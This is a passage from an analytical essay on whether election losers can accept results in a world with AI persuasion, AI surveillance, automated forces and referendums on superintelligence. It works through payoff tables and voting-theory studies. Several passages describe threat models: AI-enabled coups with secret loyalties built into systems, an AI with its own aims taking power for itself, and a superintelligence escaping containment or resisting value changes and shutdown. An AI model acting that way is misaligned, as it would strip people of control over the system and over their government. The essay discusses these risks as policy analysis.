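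In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) argues that if the winning side in a citizen-initiated referendum used a powerful AI persuasion machine, the losers may reasonably doubt the result even when the vote was technically free and fair. His evidence does not fully support this concern. He lists the Brexit vote among elections that AI interference disrupted, and he expects personalised messages to be vastly more effective than broadcast ones, whereas the 2025 experiments found that personalisation added very little.

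If the losers believe that AI has made the government unbeatable, they could run out of patience, whether or not they are right. Requiring campaigns to disclose their use of AI could help, even if it doesn't make the messages less persuasive, because the losers could then see that both sides had used AI.

Altman also expects AI to make it much cheaper to draft a citizens' initiative and collect the signatures, and he fears a flood of hasty votes. But in countries that allow such initiatives, the lower cost would help people who have lost a referendum, because they would no longer have to wait for somebody in power to reopen the question.

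### Watching people and controlling what they read

AI surveillance is more likely than AI persuasion to give a government a lasting advantage, because both sides can use chatbots but only the government controls the police. In *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence*, a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, Bergamini (2026) warns that governments could use AI for mass surveillance, predictive policing and censorship of political opinions, and that this discourages people from taking part in politics, though she does not measure how much.

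An opposition party needs people to donate money, attend meetings and stand for office. If teachers or building contractors think the government will find out and punish them, some will stay away. The party then has fewer candidates and less money at the next election, even if officials count every vote honestly.

A government can also influence what chatbots tell people, through laws or its contracts. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues are more concerned about companies' influence over government. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, they argue that when governments build their services on AI from private companies, authority over public values moves from elected officials to those companies. Either way, the opposition's chances of winning depend on companies it can't vote out or a government it can remove only by winning.

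Surveillance also weakens one of rulers' reasons to hold elections, because it gives them another way to find out who might resist. Surveillance used to take a great many people. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and more than 170,000 informants in a country of 16 million. AI systems that can listen to calls and read messages would let a small staff do much of that work.

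But information was not enough to save the East German government. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The authorities had assembled police, soldiers and militia to stop them, but these forces held back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

### Force that does not depend on numbers

Przeworski wrote in 1999 that democracy is remarkable because "people who have guns obey those without them." He conceded that once professionals wage war, votes no longer predict who would win a fight.

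The number of people on the losing side has still mattered, because soldiers and officials are people who can refuse orders. In March 1920 the right-wing politician Wolfgang Kapp and a brigade of rebel troops seized Berlin. The elected government fled, and millions of workers went on strike. Senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and he gave up after four days. In December 2024 the president of South Korea, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. A commander later testified that Yoon had ordered them to drag the lawmakers out, but the soldiers did not. The lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it within hours.

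Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove the need for many people to cooperate in a coup. A leader could replace soldiers, police and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that everyone else thinks are neutral. Or a few people in a company or government could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack or design weapons faster than anyone could respond.

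This does not require a robot for every soldier, since small forces have carried out many coups while the rest of the army stayed in its barracks. Office work is also easier to automate than fighting, and Kapp failed largely because he lacked clerks and officials. He would have been much harder to force out if he had had AI systems that could run the ministries and pay the bills. The strikers would also have had less power if the economy had not needed their work, as it might not if it comes to depend on AI in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe.

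All this is still a forecast. Today's drones need people to build, maintain and direct them, and no army can hold a city without soldiers. The argument is about what a government could do if it no longer needed people for those jobs either.

### Reworking the example

In the worked example, rebellion was worth 4 because the losers had a 45 percent chance of winning a fight. If automated forces cut that chance to 20 percent, rebellion would be worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.5, or 1.5.

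Suppose the winners lock everything, leaving the losers with a position worth 3. Previously, the losers would have fought rather than accept this. Now they comply, because they could expect only 1.5 from fighting.

The winners don't have to stop there. They only need to leave the losers slightly more than a fight would bring:

| Losers' chance of winning a fight | Value of fighting | Smallest permanent share the losers would accept | Most the winners could keep |
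|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4.0 | 40 percent | 6.0 |
| 0.35 | 3.0 | 30 percent | 7.0 |
| 0.20 | 1.5 | 15 percent | 8.5 |
| 0.05 | 0 | Nothing | 10.0 |

With a 5 percent chance of success, the losers gain nothing by fighting even if the winners take everything forever.

Wealth also makes losers put up with more, but a war between rich people hurts the winners too, so both sides have reason to avoid one. Automated forces would make a fight hopeless for the side without them, while the side that owns them would lose machines instead of soldiers and would not need to persuade anyone to die for it.

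### The last election that counts

The shift would take time, and the losers could see it coming. Suppose everyone expects that whoever wins the next election will finish building the automated forces, cancel all later elections and leave the other side 15 percent of the pie. Winning that election is then worth 8.5 and losing it is worth 1.5. The losers of the last election still have a 45 percent chance of winning a fight today, so fighting is worth 4.

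If each side has an even chance of winning the coming election, complying is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 8.5 + 0.5 × 1.5), or 4.8. This is the same as when elections continued forever, so the losers still wait. But they are much more sensitive to any bias than before. If the incumbent has a 75 percent chance of winning, complying is worth only about 3.2, compared with 4.64 in the ordinary model, and the losers do better to fight immediately.

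The break-even point falls from 94 percent to about 63 percent, and the vote advantage that the losers can bear falls from nearly five points to about one. The government-friendly chatbot imagined earlier, worth 2 points, would be harmless in a country where people expected many more elections, but could lead to a revolt in one where they expected this election to be the last.

The small effects researchers have found in persuasion experiments are reassuring only while elections are repeated. The danger of conflict is greatest before automation is complete. If a government announced in the year before a vote that it would replace half its soldiers with machines, its opponents would have a strong reason to act during that year, even if the government meant no harm.

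### What could still restrain the winners

Countries could build checks into AI systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against AI that helps with coups, audits that look for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for more than one group. A military AI that refused to arrest lawmakers would do what the soldiers in Seoul did, and more reliably. But a government that wanted obedient AI could turn to another supplier, as the quick offers from Anthropic's competitors showed. The check is much stronger if the law imposes it on every supplier and opposition legislators can inspect the systems. The losers need to know that the check works, or it won't make them more willing to wait.

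Foreign countries might punish a government that cancelled elections. In the model, this restrains the winners only if the punishment follows from the cancellation itself, because the harm of a civil war won't deter them if the losers are never going to start one. With the losers at 20 percent, a government could keep 8.5 by cancelling elections, compared with 5.2 for holding office when elections are a fair coin toss. Sanctions or isolation would have to take more than 3.3 from it, about a third of the total. Small countries that depend on trade might lose that much, but the countries that lead in AI are among the hardest to punish.

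The opposition could also use AI to organise, expose abuses and defend its communications. If this raised its chance of winning a fight from 20 back to 35 percent, the winners would have to double the share they left the opposition. Published model weights would help because the government couldn't recall them, which is one of the better arguments for publishing them. However, the weights would not give the opposition drones, data centres or access to the state's records. AI would probably help the opposition more in keeping an election fair than in winning a fight after one.

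Someone planning a coup with AI would also have to trust the AI. A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* notes that a person who uses AI to seize a country can't easily have people oversee it at the same time, so an AI with its own aims could take power for itself. This risk might deter a careful usurper, as dictators have long feared their own generals. But it doesn't help the losers much, since they would be shut out of power whether the usurper or the AI ended up in charge.

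### Obeying without consenting

If losers have a 20 percent chance of winning a fight, they obey in a country with fair elections, where complying is worth 4.8 to them, and also in one where the winners have locked everything in, where it is worth 3. The two countries look alike from outside, since people in both pay their taxes and the streets are quiet. But only in the first do the losers still have the reason Przeworski gave for accepting defeat.

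Consent is clearest when people could refuse with little risk. Lévesque still ran Quebec's government when he told his supporters to accept defeat, and Kretschmann headed the state government when he agreed to help build the station he had opposed. Automated forces and surveillance would make refusal risky for everyone outside the government, so observers could less often tell acceptance from fear. Surveys would not solve this problem, because people who think the government is reading their messages have good reason to tell interviewers they are satisfied.

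The winners would have the same difficulty. A government whose opponents never protest may sincerely conclude that they now accept its rule, as some Unionists in Northern Ireland did in the quiet decades before 1968. Protests eventually proved those Unionists wrong. Under automated policing, such protests might never happen, and the government could remain mistaken for as long as the system worked.

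## Whether a minority could accept a permanent decision about AI

Suppose 50 million people vote in a referendum on whether companies in their country may build superintelligence, and 55 percent vote Yes. The campaign was reasonably honest, the count was accurate, and the companies can start work the next morning. The 22.5 million people who voted No think the system may permanently escape human control. Most of them will comply, since they can do little else. It is harder to say whether they have good reason to accept the result as binding.

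### Who would lose such a vote today

At present Americans would probably vote the other way. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a late September 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette. In it, 58 percent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion, and 61 percent expected humans to keep little or no control over it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly.

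Far fewer people want a complete halt. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options for what AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them only to slow down. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

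Support for a ban can look much larger when it is part of a package. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new regulator exists. In a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it, according to Common Dreams. Support can also vary with a question's wording. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, support for government oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on how the question described it.

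Americans would probably reject a referendum that only asked whether to allow superintelligence, and the losers would be people who want to build it soon. They might approve one that promised strict safety rules, and the losers would then include many people who never want it built.

The dispute over AI does not divide people by party. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. People who lose a vote on AI would therefore have allies in both parties on other issues, unlike Northern Ireland's nationalists.

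### What the 45 percent still have

Opponents of building can still win a later vote, but it must come before the companies finish. If the work takes eight years, they will have one or two general elections. They need to gain five points, which would happen about one time in twenty in the earlier example, where ordinary events shifted the vote with a standard deviation of three points. A serious accident could change far more minds, so their real chances may be better. But nobody can tell them when the last useful election will be, because the companies might finish early.

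Opponents who lose a permanent decision about AI can also win on other issues, such as schools or taxes. Those wins are worth something if the system obeys the elected government. But if the opponents are right about the danger, those gains will disappear along with everything else. The wins are therefore worth most to them if their fears turn out to be wrong.

Waldron's argument from equal respect holds up better, because letting the 45 percent decide for everyone would give their judgment more weight than other people's. But people who vote in twenty years deserve the same respect, and a majority that takes away their power to decide gives their judgment no weight. The 45 percent can therefore accept that the majority was entitled to decide for today's voters and still deny that it was entitled to decide for later ones.

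The argument from fair procedure is that the losers would have agreed to majority rule before they knew which side they would be on. Even if they would have, this is weak evidence that the rule protects them, because people make this choice badly. In *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, an experiment with groups of five, participants chose a voting rule for a project before they knew how much they would gain or lose from it. They tended to choose balanced rules even when protecting the minority required something else, and the groups lost a good deal of money as a result.

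Condorcet's theorem doesn't give the opponents much reason to trust the majority. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, share Gosepath's doubt that real voters meet its assumptions, and point out that experts could use it to argue that only they should vote. The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether people could control a particular AI system is such a question, but whether a 5 percent risk of disaster is worth taking may not be.

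What voters know also matters. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, found that Americans who knew more about current AI were more likely to support strong regulation. If that is generally true, a narrow Yes could depend on the voters who know least about AI. But people who know a lot about a technology can still be wrong about its future.

The opponents have a strong reason to keep the peace, since an uprising would certainly hurt people while the disaster they fear may never happen. But if a two-year delay would do the winners little harm and persuade half the opponents, it is hard to see why only the losers should show restraint.

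The opponents have good reasons to obey, and equal respect gives them a reason to treat the vote as binding at first. That reason weakens as the AI system nears completion, unless somebody can still stop it.

### If the country votes to wait

Now suppose that 55 percent vote No. The 45 percent who wanted to build superintelligence can campaign again immediately, and a later Yes would give them what they wanted, so on Przeworski's account they are ordinary losers.

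But some of the minority will not live to see a later vote. If superintelligence would have produced a cure for a disease that kills 20,000 people in the country every year, a five-year delay would lead to 100,000 more deaths, which the victims' families could not undo by winning the next referendum.

People who agree about the risks may still have opposite interests. Suppose building an AI now has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone soon afterwards, and building it in ten years, with better safety methods, has a 5 percent chance. If it goes well, new treatments will add some years to everyone's life.

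- An 80-year-old expects to live eight more years without the treatments, and will probably die before they arrive if the country waits. With one extra year from the treatments, building now gives them 0.9 × 9, or 8.1 years on average, which is slightly better than waiting.
- A 20-year-old expects sixty more years. If the treatments add twenty, building now gives them 0.9 × 80, or 72 years. Waiting gives them ten safe years and then 0.95 × 70, for a total of 76.5.

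The 80-year-old who votes to build is not being reckless, but the 20-year-old has much more at stake. On these figures, the 80-year-old loses about a tenth of a year if the vote is No, while the 20-year-old loses four and a half years if it is Yes.

Supporters of building can add that waiting might never end. Each new majority could decide to wait another ten years, and meanwhile a pandemic or a war might kill people a superintelligence could have saved. A rule against building until the system is provably safe could amount to a permanent ban if such proof is impossible.

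Opponents of building can answer that both votes cause permanent losses, but voters can still reverse a decision to wait. If that decision was wrong, people would die every year until a majority corrected it, but a wrong decision to build might leave no majority with the power to correct it. This difference matters less if another country is about to build superintelligence anyway.

How much weight this deserves depends on how likely people are to lose control. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million should care more about the patients who die waiting, but at one in ten, losing the power to decide is a much bigger loss than a delay.

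### People who had no vote

The 27.5 million people who voted Yes are about a third of one percent of the world's population. Steingrüber and Baum describe the democratic ideal for AI as giving everyone it affects a say in the constraints on it, which is meant to make any authority over them legitimate. No national referendum on superintelligence could come close to that ideal, because most of the people affected would live in other countries.

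Foreigners have a stronger complaint about a vote to build AI than about a vote to wait, because building puts them at risk when they had no say in the decision. Waiting may deny them the benefits, but their own governments can still choose to build if they have the money and the chips. Patients in poor countries could reasonably complain about either decision.

If a second vote were held ten years later, everyone who was between 8 and 17 at the first referendum would be old enough to take part. Suppose that by then six million of the 50 million voters have died and six million young people have replaced them. If those who died had voted 60 to 40 for building and the newcomers vote 60 to 40 against, support falls from 55 to 52.6 percent. The young would still need to change some older people's minds to reverse the result.

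Future generations can't vote on the decision, whenever it is made. They have an interest in existing, which counts against taking a serious risk of extinction, and in inheriting a richer and healthier world, which counts against waiting too long.

### What economists have found about waiting

Economists have studied whether a group should vote on an irreversible project now or wait until its members know more. *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) models a group that can adopt a project permanently or postpone it and vote again. In each period, some members gain from the project and others lose. At the first vote, members know whether they would gain or lose in the current period, but they learn whether they would gain or lose later only just before the second vote.

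Suppose a large electorate in which each person has an even chance of gaining in each period. A bad project gives each gainer 20 and costs each loser 80, so it costs people 30 on average in every period. Someone who would gain now compares two options:

- If the country builds now, they get 20 in this period and expect to lose 30 in the next, for a total of −10.
- If it waits, and the second vote needs only a simple majority, the project has an even chance of passing. They expect half of −30, or −15.

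They vote to build now, although they expect the project to make them worse off, because they fear it will pass later anyway, when they may be among the losers.

If the project needs two-thirds of the votes, it will almost never pass the second time, since only about half of people will gain from it. Waiting is then worth about 0, which is better than −10, and nobody votes to build. For a good project that gives gainers 80 and costs losers 20, the high threshold has the opposite effect:

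| Project | Voter | Build now | Wait, then simple majority | Wait, then two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains of 20, losses of 80 | Would gain now | −10 | −15 | 0 |
| Gains of 80, losses of 20 | Would lose now | 10 | 15 | 0 |

Under simple majority, people who would lose from the good project hold out at first for a second vote. Under the two-thirds rule, they support it immediately because they can't count on another chance.

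Messner and Polborn find that if all such projects are equally likely, the best single threshold for both votes lies between 7/11, about 63.6 percent, and two-thirds. The 55 percent in the imagined referendum would fall short of that threshold. When a group can't postpone the decision, a simple majority rule is best.

The opponents of building shouldn't rely on this too heavily. If the two votes can have different thresholds, the best combination is close to half for the first and at least 7/11 for the second. The 55 percent would then win on the first vote. If the country had voted to wait, people who wanted to build would need a much larger majority the next time.

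Having the option to postpone a decision can make a group worse off, though it never does this to an individual. Messner and Polborn find that when both votes use the same threshold, voters are worse off on average than if they had to decide once and for all. This is an argument against second votes, but it doesn't apply if the thresholds differ in the way just described.

In Messner and Polborn's model, everybody knows how much the project would benefit gainers and harm losers, and learns only which group they are in. The main reason for waiting on superintelligence is the hope of learning whether it is dangerous. The model leaves this out, and including it would make waiting more valuable. Messner and Polborn also show that the more stable people's interests are, the closer the best voting threshold is to a simple majority. This may apply to superintelligence, since someone who opposes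 it because they believe it could kill them will probably feel the same in five years.

### What people learn only by trying

Waiting does not always teach people anything. *Learning While Voting* (Strulovici 2010) studies groups that can learn who gains from a reform only by trying it, and can abandon it at any time.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla each get 10 a year under their present arrangement. A new one would give 16 a year to people it suits and nothing to the others. Ann knows that it suits her, while Ben and Carla each have a 30 percent chance that it suits them. They could find out from a brief trial.

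If Carla could decide alone, she would try the new arrangement and go back if it did not suit her, which gives her 0.3 × 16 + 0.7 × 10 = 11.8 on average. But the three decide by majority. There is a 30 percent chance that the new arrangement suits Ben, and then he and Ann will keep it whatever Carla wants, so she can expect only 0.3 × 16 = 4.8. Otherwise she has the deciding vote and can expect 11.8. Her overall average is 0.3 × 4.8 + 0.7 × 11.8 = 9.7, less than the 10 she has now. Ben reasons in the same way, so he and Carla vote against even a trial, although it would raise the group's expected total from 30 to about 32.5.

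Strulovici calls this danger the "loser trap". A unanimity rule can remove it. If all three must agree to keep the new arrangement after the trial, Carla can expect 0.09 × 16 + 0.91 × 10 = 10.54, so she will agree to try it. But under this rule the group will often give up a reform that benefits most of its members.

People who oppose superintelligence may be in Carla's position. Some might accept a limited trial if they were sure they could stop it afterwards. They have good reason to refuse if they expect the people who profit from the trial to keep it going.

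Strulovici finds that a group can reach the best overall result when the vote threshold for continuing a reform rises over time on a fixed schedule. If a reform is good, more people should discover over time that they gain from it, so continuing it should require more votes. Committing to a reform for a fixed period, such as five years, doesn't generally work as well, because people can't act on what they learn in the meantime.

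All this assumes that the news from a trial is mostly good news about who gains. If the news instead comes as occasional disasters, people grow more confident with every month that passes without one. Strulovici shows that a majority that hasn't yet suffered may then continue the trial for too long, because it ignores those who have. Superintelligence is closer to this case, since it might behave well for years before doing something catastrophic. But in his model people can return to the old arrangement, and he leaves irreversible decisions for later research.

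Real groups may not behave as the theory predicts. In *Collective experimentation*, a laboratory study of a similar model, simple majority rule did better than the rule that was best in theory, which allowed no votes while the experiment was running.

### Stages, expiry dates and second votes

These ideas suggest a referendum that approves only the next step. Companies could first build the system in isolated facilities, then let outsiders test it, and then offer it to the public. Each stage would need a new vote, with a higher threshold than the last. The 55 percent would be enough to approve the first stage but might fall short of the threshold for public release.

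For opponents, staged approval is much better than one vote, but only if every vote comes before the point of no return, and nobody knows where that point is. If a system can escape from an isolated facility, only the vote on the first stage is certain to come before it.

If a permission to build or a ban expires after, say, five years, the people who want to keep it must win another vote. An expiry date on a ban would be the fairest offer to people who wanted to build and were outvoted, since they would know when their next chance was coming.

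The superintelligence statement that Transformer reports sets conditions for ending a ban rather than a date. Its signatories, who include Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and former national security officials, want the ban to last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely, and "strong public buy-in". These conditions protect the public if the science goes slowly, but supporters of building would not know when they could try again, and somebody would have to judge whether the conditions had been met. A 55 percent vote, for example, would hardly count as strong public buy-in.

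A scheduled second vote could take place just before the companies switch on the finished system. Quebec's government promised something similar in 1980, a second referendum once it had negotiated. Voters would know much more by the second vote. But the companies would have spent enormous sums, and voters might approve the system because cancelling it looked wasteful, a concern that probably swayed some voters in Stuttgart.

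Holding the second vote after the system is running would be worse. The Bryson Gillette survey's definition of superintelligence includes being better than people at persuasion. If voters had spent a year talking to such a system, a large majority for keeping it would be weak evidence that keeping it was wise.

Another argument for voting again is that no vote measures exactly what a people wants. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025), a paper about software that summarises public opinion, argues that any picture of the collective will is an approximation, which people should question periodically and treat as a guide rather than as settled. This applies to referendums too, though a country that questioned every result would struggle to carry out its decisions.

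### AI whose values can change

People could also try to keep the decision open after the system exists by building AI whose values follow public opinion. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines that the researchers who founded the field of AI at Dartmouth College in 1956 had succeeded in building an AI system and had given it the values of their time. If people had come to rely on it as much as they rely on today's chatbots, it would now seem repressive and would hold back moral change.

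In her method, developers first ask many people to compare pairs of answers, and use the results to learn a few basic scoring functions. Each person's preferences are a mixture of these functions, so a short list of numbers is enough to imitate that person's judgments. A "jury" of these imitations then votes on several possible answers, and the AI gives the winner. When values change, developers put some of the original questions to new people and calculate only their mixtures, which takes far less work than training the system again.

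For the 45 percent, this would be a partial substitute for the next election. They couldn't remove the system, but they could change its behaviour by persuading enough people. They could also see how the jury voted, which is impossible when developers blend everyone's preferences into a single score.

The method is still a proof of concept. Freedman tested it on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, giving each century the same number of jury seats. Someone has to decide how long people keep their seats after they die, and she also analyses a jury that includes only a moving window of generations. The basic functions stay fixed, so the system may be unable to represent a value that nobody held at the start. A group could also lose every jury vote and so remain a persistent minority.

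Above all, somebody has to keep updating the jury. A government that liked the current answers could stop asking new people, and a superintelligence with its own goals might not let anyone change the answers. The method makes updating easy, which helps if the people in charge want to do it.

### Rivals and reviews on paper

These safeguards take time, and other countries may not wait. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump opposes slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. Most voters seem less worried. In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

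Trump's objection is serious, but its strength depends on the odds. Suppose that building now carries a 10 percent risk of disaster, and building carefully in ten years carries a 4 percent risk. If a reckless rival builds first, the risk is 20 percent. Waiting is then safer if the rival has less than a 37.5 percent chance of building first. That chance also depends on whether the country waits, since a rival that sees it waiting may feel less need to hurry.

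Reviews can also become a formality. In 2001 the US Congress gave the government new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act and set 16 of them to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It extended the other two several times, but they lapsed in March 2020 because the House and the Senate had not agreed on a renewal.

An expiry date can work even when politicians do nothing, but only if doing nothing ends the activity. When a legal power to tap phones expires, officials have to stop using it. A superintelligence would not stop running just because its permit had lapsed. Someone would have to be willing and able to switch it off.
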